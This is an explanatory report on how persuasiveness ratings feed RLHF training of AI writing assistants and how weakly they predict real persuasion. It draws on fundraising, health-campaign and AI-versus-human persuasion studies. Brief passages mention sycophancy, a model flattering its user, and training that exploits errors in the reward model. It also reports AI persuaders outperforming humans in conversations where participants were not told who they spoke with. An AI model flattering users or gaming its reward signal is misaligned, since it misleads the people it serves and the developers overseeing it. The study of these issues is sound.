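# Persuasiveness Ratings and Real-World Persuasion in Training AI Writing Assistants

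## Writers, recipients and the meanings of persuasiveness

An AI writing assistant is a program that drafts or revises text at a user's request. Current assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word across enormous collections of writing. Hundreds of millions of people use AI in this way, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Much of the text they ask for is meant to influence someone else, such as a cover letter meant to get an interview or a complaint meant to get a refund. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two texts is better, but the text people judge more persuasive may not persuade more. The word "persuasive" also covers three separate achievements, which are changing a person's opinion, getting that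 person to act and keeping that person's trust.

In this report, the writer is the user who asks an assistant for a text and sends it to someone else. The recipient is the person the writer hopes to persuade. A rater is anyone who scores the text for persuasiveness, whether the writer, a recipient, a paid annotator or another AI model.

### The letter to lapsed donors

Suppose the coordinator of a small hospice charity wants to write to 2,000 lapsed donors, and an AI assistant gives her two drafts of a letter. Draft A is 120 words long. It thanks the donor for their last gift, explains what the money bought, gives the price of one night's nursing and includes a reply slip. Draft B is twice as long and reads far better. It opens with a patient's last birthday, promises that any gift will transform a family's life, and mentions a supporter who has just given $250. The coordinator immediately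 prefers B. She also has a paid panel of former donors read both drafts, then posts each draft to 1,000 of the lapsed donors, chosen at random. This example and all the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's rating, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Recipients' average rating, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Attitude change, on a 0–100 scale of support | +4 | +4 |
| Action: average share of a $1 bonus given away | 24 cents | 21 cents |
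| Field outcome: gifts within eight weeks | 42 gifts averaging $30 ($1,260) | 28 gifts averaging $38 ($1,064) |
| Lasting relationship: requests to leave the mailing list | 5 | 16 |

The writer's rating comes first and takes no extra work, since the coordinator has to choose a draft anyway. The company behind the assistant can have it within seconds if its software records her choice. The rating reflects both her own taste and her prediction of how 2,000 strangers will respond to the letter.

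A recipient's rating at least comes from the kind of person the message is meant to persuade. Communication researchers call such ratings perceived message effectiveness, an estimate of how favorably recipients will judge a message's persuasive potential. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* explains that campaign designers use them to screen messages before launch and to monitor audiences afterwards. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a study of charity appeals, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants how far they agreed that a post "makes me want to donate", had a convincing message, and gave a compelling reason to consider donating. The answers take minutes to collect, and in the first of the study's two experiments each participant earned a dollar, plus a ten-cent bonus, for six posts. But only the "want to donate" item measures the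 reader's own inclination. A person can sincerely call an appeal convincing and have no intention of giving, which is why Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, class such ratings as a proxy, a measure used in place of the result of interest because it is easier to get.

Attitude change is the shift in recipients' stated opinions that a text causes, and measuring it requires a control group. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which about 47% of people who read an article agreed with its thesis, compared with about 24% of people who had read nothing. The article's effect was therefore only the difference, about 23 percentage points. Researchers have to compute this effect from group averages because no single recipient can observe it. They also need many participants, because the differences between texts tend to be small. Röttger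 and colleagues recruited 7,996 people to compare how far AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs moved opinion, and found a difference of 1.41 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers usually measure attitude change in the same session, and Noels and colleagues found that follow-ups weeks later are rare.

An action is something the recipient does because of the message, such as signing, replying or giving. Caffier and colleagues let participants keep their ten-cent bonus or split it among six real charities, and then paid the money out. AI-written appeals received higher ratings and larger donations in both experiments, although the absolute difference in donations was small. So ratings and actions do not always diverge as they do in the invented panel. However, ten cents is very little to give up, and people in a paid study know that somebody is watching them.

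That objection doesn't apply to a field outcome, because it comes from the setting where people normally use the message. Here the outcome is the money donors mail in, which the charity observes after some weeks. The test costs the charity printing, postage and whatever the losing letter failed to raise. In the example, A brings in more money even though B draws the larger average gift. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* describes a similar test that a large nonprofit ran on real lapsed donors. Some received a letter that mentioned another donor's relatively high gift. Compared with donors whose letter mentioned a low gift, their average donation was $14.95, or 45%, higher, but their probability of giving was 4.1% lower. The two groups already differed before the mailing, and the estimates depend on a statistical correction for that. A letter can therefore do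 better on one field outcome and worse on another, so somebody has to decide which one counts.

A small charity may also have too few donors to measure field outcomes reliably. If A and B worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap of 14 gifts or more in about one such test in eleven. The coordinator would have to post roughly 2,700 copies of each letter to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, but she has only 2,000 donors in all.

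The last consideration is the relationship with the recipient, which only the sender can track, and only by keeping records for years. A message can succeed this month but make later ones less likely to succeed. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, ran a field experiment with a charity in which reminders raised donations but also substantially raised the number of people who left the mailing list. Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders* estimates that one reminder reduced the solicitation's total gains by a third once the lost future gifts were counted over a donor's lifetime.

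People with long experience of donors can misjudge this end of the sequence badly. In *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?*, Samek and Longfield (2019) reported experiments at 67 public television stations and a national nonprofit that randomly assigned nearly 600,000 donors to get a thank-you call or no call. Fundraising professionals predicted that the calls would raise the share who gave again by about 80%. The share was about 30% with or without a call, give or take less than one percentage point, and the researchers found no effect on giving up to five years later. To explain the misjudgment, they point out that most charities run no field experiments and rely instead on stories of pleasantly surprised donors and on surveys in which donors say a call would make them give. A fundraiser who watched only how donors reacted to the calls would also have concluded that they worked,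 because donors who responded warmly did give again more often than those who responded badly. Presumably, people who already liked the station both enjoyed the call and renewed.

### How ratings enter training

Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a language model what people like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work took as its standard. Contractors hired by OpenAI first wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new responses, the reward model scored each one, and an algorithm adjusted the language model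 to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score that training raises is called the reward signal.

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe, it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Turning the choices into a score takes a small piece of mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that every response y to a request x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers draft B to draft A is then

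P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, B) − r(x, A).

If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either draft. If B's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses B 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Training searches for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and the score has no natural zero and no unit. A high score means that raters would probably pick this draft over others, and it carries information about gifts only if the raters' choices did.

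Some newer methods train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but they learn from the same choices. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several sources of these choices: paid annotators who compare responses in a special interface, chat products that show a user two answers side by side, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. He puts the price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A preference from another AI model costs less than a cent. Ratings are attractive when the alternative takes eight weeks and a few thousand stamps.

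Lambert also calls the reward signal a proxy objective at best. To limit this problem, developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Without one, training can exploit errors in the reward model.

If the hospice coordinator's choice became training data, the record would contain her request, B as the preferred response and A as the rejected one, but not the gift counts of 42 and 28. Training on this record would make the assistant's later appeals slightly more like B.

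### The person who scores and the person to persuade

With a question-answering assistant, the rater is often the person who will use the answer. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle may be fooled by a confident wrong answer, but trying it will show them whether the limescale comes off, and their next rating can reflect that. A hospice coordinator who uses a writing assistant to draft a fundraising letter rates it before any donor has received it. She may never learn which sentence made a donor give or throw the letter away.

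Hired annotators do not close this gap. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, and 45.6% of the requests behind their comparison data asked the model to generate text, while another 6.6% asked for rewriting. When such a text had a recipient, the contractor judging it was a third party. The researchers say that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the research team. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. When the prompt asks for a letter, neither answer takes the recipient's judgment into account.

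Röttger and colleagues measured writers' preferences and readers' impressions separately. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions, received an AI version they could edit, and said which one they would rather use to explain their opinion. They chose the AI version in 63% of cases and had edited it in only 23%. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without being told about the AI. These readers judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI version than when they read the writers' own words. Most writers said they did not want this effect.

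Yet the AI versions moved recipients' opinions further, by the 1.41 points already mentioned. In a game where each reader could entrust up to 20 pence to the author, AI-assisted authors also received 1.56 pence more. So writers preferred the AI versions and recipients responded better to them, but those versions gave a less accurate impression of the writers. When the researchers used reward models to select AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's stance, the added extremity shrank by about 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Training on writers' choices would therefore tend to undo the correction.

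### An argument against training on ratings alone

The case for worrying about ratings as a reward signal has four premises.

1. Ratings of persuasiveness track persuasive effects only weakly.
2. Some features of a text raise its ratings and lower its success with recipients.
3. Training on ratings amplifies those features.
4. Developers can obtain signals that track success better.

If all four premises are true, developers who want an assistant whose texts succeed should not rely on ratings alone. The argument needs each premise. Ratings that track success only weakly are not necessarily harmful. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correction for measurement error, and a proxy with a modest positive correlation can still pick the better draft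 more often than chance. Ratings do harm only if some features please raters but hurt the writer's chances with recipients. Draft B's promise to transform a family's life may be one such feature, because the coordinator may find it moving while a donor who has read forty such letters may not.

Even then, the damage might be slight if such features were rare and stayed rare. The claim about amplification addresses this possibility by considering what happens when an optimizer, rather than a single coordinator, makes the choice many thousands of times. A developer could accept all of this and still reasonably carry on as before, because a flawed signal that costs a cent or a dollar is better than an excellent one that nobody can collect. The claim that better signals are within reach is meant to answer this objection.

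Whether each premise is true also depends on who does the rating and what counts as success. Recipients' ratings might predict attitude change fairly well while writers' ratings barely predict it, and either might predict this month's gifts but not which people then leave the mailing list. In the hospice example, ratings mislead if success means the total raised, but not if it means the size of the average gift.

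## How well judgments of persuasiveness predict persuasion

Communication research offers mixed evidence for the premise that ratings track persuasive effects only weakly. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of .41 across 40 estimates, which is respectable for questionnaire research. It concluded that ratings had proved useful in campaign design and where the real effect is hard or impossible to measure. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested the link more directly by reviewing 35 studies, which contained 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The message with the higher average rating was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

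### Ranking readers and ranking messages

A small part of the contrast comes from correcting for measurement error. Questionnaires measure ratings and attitudes with some error, which weakens any correlation between them. To estimate the correlation without this error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If both reliabilities were .8, an observed correlation of .33 would become .41.

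The main reason is that one review's correlation of .41 comes from comparing people, while O'Keefe's 58% comes from comparing messages. The correlation means that people who rate a message highly also tend to hold more favorable attitudes toward what it recommends. Suppose six people each read one of two messages, rate it and report how far their opinion moved.

| Reader | Message | Rating | Opinion change |
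|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | B | 7 | 6 |

Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and opinion change is about .83, twice the figure in the meta-analysis. But message B has a higher average rating than A (5 against 4) and a smaller average opinion change (4 against 5), so a campaign that chose the better-rated message would choose the less persuasive one.

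The correlation can be this high even though the higher-rated message changed opinions less, because it mostly reflects differences among people who read the same message. Ratings and opinion change both average 4.5 overall. Subtracting 4.5 from each reader's rating and opinion change, multiplying the two results, and adding up the six products gives 14.5. Differences among people who read the same message contribute +16, because within each message ratings and opinion change rise together. The difference between the two messages, which is the only part that bears on the choice between A and B, contributes −1.5. Dividing 14.5 by 17.5, the sum of squared distances from the average for either measure, gives a correlation of .83.

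O'Keefe made this point in a later essay and used a passage from his own 2018 review as an especially clear example of the mistake. He argued that a positive correlation across individuals is compatible with a positive, zero or negative message-level correlation, which is the correlation between messages' average ratings and their average effects. Some studies that other researchers had cited in favor of ratings could not have been used to rank messages. In one, on HIV testing, every participant saw the same three ads and booklet.

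He also suggested why the correlation across individuals is so often positive. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an antismoking ad convincing, and a committed smoker will probably find it stupid. Six months later the first smoker is more likely to have quit, even if the ad influenced neither of them. Consistent with this, nonsmokers tend to rate antismoking messages higher than smokers do, and people who have had the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, tend to rate messages about it higher than people who haven't. Likewise, a lapsed donor who was about to support the hospice anyway would presumably score either letter highly. The coordinator could use such scores to decide whom to write to, but they would not help her choose between drafts A and B.

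So the .41 neither supports nor undermines the premise, and the evidence for weak tracking has to come from comparisons between messages.

### How much a score of 58% shows

O'Keefe's result is compatible with ratings being either worthless or modestly useful. If the 151 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. Many pairs come from the same study and share a message, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Under simple assumptions, 58% corresponds to a message-level correlation of about .25. But when O'Keefe computed a rank correlation within each study and averaged the results, he got −.05. A study with five messages supplies ten pairs but only one correlation, and this difference in weighting may explain why the two results differ.

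*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes two pretests from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which participants rated the persuasiveness of many short messages. Several messages scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers used the ratings to choose four messages, which they showed to separate groups of people. All four increased people's intentions to follow public health guidance, compared with seeing no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to work better at first, but not when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

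One defense of ratings is that rival messages often differ very little in their true effects, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the result of an experiment. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) observe that message designers would ideally know of design choices that dependably produce large differences in persuasiveness. Two competent drafts on the same subject usually differ much less. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, reviewed earlier experiments, mostly on vaccination messages, to estimate how much messages vary. Their best guess was that the average message moves opinion by 0.10 standard deviations, and that the true effects of different messages vary around that average with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

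From these numbers, we can calculate how often a judge who always knows which of two messages is truly more persuasive would pick the winner of an experiment. If researchers test each message on 100 people, the random error in its measured effect is about 0.10 standard deviations, more than twice the typical spread in true effects. Assuming both the effects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the judge would pick the experiment's winner in only about 62% of pairs. This rises to 72% with 450 people per message and 79% with 1,000. A score of 58% would therefore be close to the best possible if the studies in O'Keefe's review were small and their messages were this similar, but poor if the studies were large.

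The reply is good, but it shows only that ratings might be better than they look. It also implies that a good judge is less useful, because choosing correctly between two nearly equal drafts gains little. For a vaccination campaign with a typical budget of $105,000, Tappin and Hewitt estimate that testing two messages on 900 people and using the winner would raise the campaign's expected impact by about 4%, after paying for the test. Under their pessimistic assumptions, which include less variation among messages, paying for the test would lower the campaign's expected impact.

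### Asking raters a better question

Other defenders of ratings blame the wording of the questions. Researchers distinguish message perceptions (judgments of the message itself, such as whether it is convincing) from effects perceptions (judgments of its influence on the reader). Caffier and colleagues' item about whether a post "makes me want to donate" measures an effects perception, as do all three items on a scale developed at the University of North Carolina. Among adolescents who watched prevention ads, higher scores on that scale were associated with more negative attitudes toward vaping and smoking and lower susceptibility to them, with correlations between −.14 and −.37. But better wording may not change the ranking of messages much. When smokers and nonsmokers rated short messages about the chemicals in cigarette smoke, their scores on this scale and on an older scale of message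 perceptions correlated at .84.

Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, tested both kinds of question in a randomized trial. They assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either control videos or vaping-prevention ads from The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign. Over three weeks, participants watched three videos at each of three visits and completed a final survey at a fourth. The ads lowered susceptibility to vaping by the end of the trial. At the first visit, they had also received higher ratings than the control videos on both kinds of question. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the ads' effect on susceptibility passed through each kind of rating. Effects perceptions accounted for the whole effect (estimated path −.30), whereas message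 perceptions accounted for only a small part (−.04).

The ads do seem to have worked. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* reports that they also strengthened beliefs about the harms of vaping and made attitudes toward cigarettes less positive. But the trial compared prevention ads with control videos, which are much easier to tell apart than a good ad and a slightly better one. Somebody comparing two drafts from a writing assistant faces a task closer to the second. The mediation analysis has a further weakness, because the adolescents were randomly assigned to videos but not to the ratings they gave. Those who were already wary of vaping may, for that reason, have both given higher ratings and stayed less susceptible. O'Keefe explains the correlation across individuals this way, and random assignment to the videos does not rule that out.

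*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reported five studies, all of which favored the view that judging a message effective comes before persuasion and contributes to it. If people instead called a message effective only because they had noticed it changing their minds, designers would gain nothing by raising ratings. If the judgment does contribute to persuasion, a message that earns higher ratings should persuade more, other things being equal. But two drafts usually differ in other ways too. A longer or more moving draft may earn a higher rating and still be less effective overall, for instance because it leaves the reader unsure how to donate.

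### Raters outside the audience

The raters discussed so far were mostly people the messages were meant to reach, but contractors who compare outputs for an AI developer usually are not. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* (2016) measured how average ratings change when raters are outside the target audience. The researchers showed 195 people messages that recommended screening for colorectal cancer, which at the time targeted people aged 50 and over. Younger participants gave the messages lower ratings than the target audience did. Ratings were also lowest when participants were asked about themselves, higher when they were asked about people over 50, and highest when they were asked about people in general.

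A writer who asks "Will this letter persuade donors?" is asking about other people, so this second bias would tend to make her optimistic, and she may send a weak letter that she would otherwise have revised. But a bias that raises both scores equally does not affect her choice between two drafts. It does not affect training on comparisons either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If young contractors score both hospice letters one point lower than elderly donors would, their choice between the letters stays the same.

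Bias does harm when it affects one draft more than the other. Suppose a 25-year-old contractor who has never received such a letter gives draft B two extra points for the story of the patient's last birthday, while a 70-year-old donor who gets one every week gives it none. The contractor may then prefer B while the donor prefers A. The screening study found shifts in average ratings, but these don't necessarily change which message is rated higher. Developers who hire outsiders would need to know how often the preference reverses, and they could find out fairly cheaply by asking some recipients to compare the same pairs.

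*The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* may help explain where such reversals would come from. In samples of 155 students and 100 community members, people's judgments had two components, an overall evaluation of the message's impact and specific judgments of its attributes. An outsider can judge some attributes, such as whether a letter is clear, about as well as anyone, but the impact on a particular audience is harder for them to judge.

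### Professionals' predictions

Political professionals have seen many messages succeed and fail, but they also predict persuasion poorly. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, using 172 written messages about 21 political issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from real sources, including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One argued for legal cannabis by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of people supported it.

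The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages about three of the issues or to read none, then asked everyone for their opinions. They then asked 1,524 campaign professionals, pollsters and advocates, along with 21,247 members of the public, to predict how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated how much the messages changed people's opinions, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue improved predictions.

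Forecasters can't reliably pick the more persuasive messages if all of them have nearly the same effect, but evidence from campaign advertising suggests that effects usually differ. In an archive of experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, the average ad shifted people's immediate vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the type of race and the year, and individual ads varied around these averages by small but politically meaningful amounts. Stafford notes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study also disagreed with one another. If they had shared a mistaken theory of persuasion, someone could have identified and corrected it. Their scattered opinions can't be corrected that way, though averaging them should cancel some of the error.

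A comparison of commercial advertisements is consistent with that. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compared ways to predict which of two ads for the same kind of product would be more effective. Expert judgment was right for 55% of pairs. Copy testing, in which consumers respond to an ad before its release, was right for 59%, almost exactly the figure in O'Keefe's review. Combining several people's predictions improved accuracy substantially. The most accurate method, at 75% of pairs, was a checklist on which raters scored how closely each ad followed persuasion principles drawn from earlier research. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a better rating procedure, but the study measured effectiveness by how well people remembered the ad the next day, and people can remember an ad without being persuaded by it.

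Academics' forecasts have been similarly inaccurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analyzed five studies in which 640 professional behavioral scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no more accurate, and often less accurate, than simple rules such as assuming that interventions have no effect. The scientists systematically overestimated how well interventions work, as the fundraisers did with thank-you calls.

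Expertise sometimes improves forecasts of persuasion. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages encouraging people to wear masks would perform against a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the actual results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. Still, every group expected larger effects than the messages had, especially on Democrats, whom the messages hardly influenced. A forecaster who overestimates every message can still rank them correctly, but overestimating them would encourage people to think they don't need to test any, which may be a more serious mistake than ranking them incorrectly.

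### Writers judging their own drafts

The practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study are also the closest to writers of any group in this evidence, because 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages. They have more practice at persuasion than most people who use a writing assistant. But a user often knows her recipient, unlike a campaign consultant writing for millions of voters. Someone asking her manager of six years for a raise may know quite well which argument will annoy him.

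When the writer doesn't know her recipients, she has to start from her own reaction to the text and adjust it. Stafford thinks people are bad at this adjustment. He suggests that the staff of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, who were mostly young, progressive and very interested in politics, may have mistaken what worked on them for what would work on swing voters. He offers this to illustrate a possible mechanism and has no measurements to support it. The same thing could happen to the hospice coordinator. She knows the families, and the story of the last birthday may affect her partly because she was there.

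She also knows what she meant, so she can hardly avoid filling in missing background when she rereads her own letter, and she may overlook a gap that would confuse a stranger. An AI draft should reduce this problem somewhat, because she didn't write the text herself. But the draft is built from facts in her request, so she still can't read it like someone who has never heard of the hospice.

Writers' preferences can nevertheless match what persuades readers. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the AI versions that most writers chose over their own prose also shifted readers' views more. This result is less informative about comparisons between two drafts by the same model, which generate most training data. Those drafts are likely to be more similar, so the writer's preference may depend mainly on tone or length.

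### Language models as judges

Developers also use AI models as cheap raters. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared such judgments with real changes of mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has changed replies to the successful argument with a delta (Δ). The researchers formed 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one reply to the same post that had not. They showed each reply separately to eight language models, told each model to play the poster, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

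The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The eight models scored between .079 and .178. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, kappa here equals twice the share of correct judgments minus one, so the models were right in about 54% to 59% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, and its 59% is about the same as the 58% for human ratings in O'Keefe's review, although the tasks differ. Models might do better if they saw both replies side by side instead of judging each alone.

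The models made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rejected about 62% of the replies that had changed someone's mind, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had not. Even so, the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the human posters. Averaging several models' judgments would therefore cancel some of their individual errors but keep the errors they share.

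Some of the shared errors concern content. People were more likely to award a delta when a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, which the researchers treat as a sign of new ideas, but the models were less likely to accept such replies. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as professional experience. Confidently worded replies succeeded more often with people, but confident wording made no clear difference to the models. The researchers also say that models respond more than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated effects were almost identical, so the evidence for this difference is weak. Both people and models favored longer replies.

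The deltas are an imperfect standard, too. A poster may have ignored a good reply because another had already made the same point, or may never have read it. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also unusual recipients. These problems limit how high any judge can score, as small samples do in the experiments on human ratings, and nobody knows by how much. The low scores are therefore better evidence that models' judgments of persuasiveness differ from people's than of how often a model would choose the wrong draft.

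Models have done better at predicting averages. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, social scientists prompted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the materials in 70 survey experiments. They then compared the simulated responses across conditions to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come merely from published results in that data. Like the human experts, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects.

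This success does not transfer directly to choosing between drafts. The 70 experiments covered many subjects and kinds of treatment, and predicting that one treatment will have a large effect and another almost none is easier than ranking several similar appeals. The researchers also tested the method on 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Given the record of individual experts, pooling probably accounts for some of those forecasts' accuracy. A developer could imitate pooling by simulating many different recipients of a letter instead of asking a model once which version is more persuasive.

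In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), researchers had language models score arguments from ChangeMyView on qualities such as how interesting and how shareable they were. They then trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict from these scores whether an argument would succeed. The recorded decisions of real recipients determined how much each score counted. A developer could do the same for fundraising letters, but would first need a collection of letters with the donors' responses.

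## AI-written and human-written messages compared

Comparing AI-written with human-written messages is another way to check whether ratings match actual persuasion. If ratings tracked persuasion closely, AI's lead over human writers should be about as large in changed opinions as in ratings. However, few researchers have measured both for the same messages, and the models studied range from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to models from 2026.

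### Ratings of single messages

Early comparisons relied largely on ratings. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 draft appeals for COVID-19 vaccination and compared them with official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) reports that readers often perceived the AI messages as more persuasive, unless the messages were labeled as AI-written. According to Noels and colleagues, Lim and Schmälzle used the open-source model Bloom to write tweets about folic acid in pregnancy, and also studied AI-written health messages with different disclosures of their source. Zhang and Gosline found that people judged ads by ChatGPT-4 to be better in quality than ads by human experts.

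The health studies are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, and official health guidance is probably easy to beat, since a government agency has to write for accuracy and caution as well as appeal. But the studies show that people had already begun to approve of AI-written text by the time of GPT-3.

### Opinions after single messages

Bai and colleagues tested short arguments for policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, some written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and others by people. The AI's arguments changed readers' support for the policies about as much as the human ones did.

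In another condition of the experiment, close to the hospice coordinator's situation, participants picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts to show to other people. Noels and colleagues report that the chosen drafts were not significantly more effective than unselected drafts. This result is discouraging for ratings, but it is weak evidence. If drafts differ as little as Tappin and Hewitt estimate, even a perfect judge choosing the best of five would gain only about 0.05 standard deviations, and an experiment with about a thousand readers would usually miss a gain of that size.

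Later comparisons of single messages gave similar results. GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, and policy arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) were about as persuasive as people's. One large study compared models from about 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) up to GPT-4. A single AI message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group, but each tenfold increase in model size added roughly the same modest amount of persuasiveness. Röttger and colleagues, however, found a lead of just over a point for AI-assisted paragraphs, though their human writers were ordinary British adults, not consultants.

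### What the average hides

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the average result for AI persuaders minus the average for human persuaders, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome and corrected for small samples, so a positive g favors AI. The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a half-point lead for AI, with an interval from about one point in favor of people to about two in favor of AI.

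The 12 results varied a good deal. The statistic I², which estimates the share of variation among results beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size, was about 76%, so the studies were probably not all measuring the same underlying difference. But I² is a proportion and doesn't measure how far apart the true differences are. Very large studies can produce a high I² even when their true results differ trivially.

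The published figures roughly imply that the true differences between AI and human persuaders have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so about 95% of similar comparisons would have a true difference between −0.18 and +0.22. On the same 100-point scale, that range runs from a 4.5-point advantage for people to a 5.5-point advantage for AI. The average of 0.02 is therefore little help in predicting whether an AI-written letter would be more persuasive than one a person wrote herself.

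Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the subject or the format explained why AI is more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. None made a significant difference on its own, but a statistical model combining all three explained 82% of the variation between studies. In that model, AI did worse with single messages than in conversations by 0.49, about ten times the gap when they tested format alone. The researchers warn that the combined model may be overfitted, since it estimates six numbers from 12 results.

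A more basic problem is that these studies can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of the model and the subject. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its single messages were stories about health and its conversations were political debates. The 12 comparisons also mix outcomes, since two are Karinshak and colleagues' ratings and most of the others measured attitudes. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

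### Conversations with debaters and canvassers

Newer models have been much more persuasive than humans in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with demonstrated skill and good reasons to try hard. In the first three of their four studies, paid online participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 0–100 scale. Software then randomly paired each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. The median conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again.

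| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Attitude change against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
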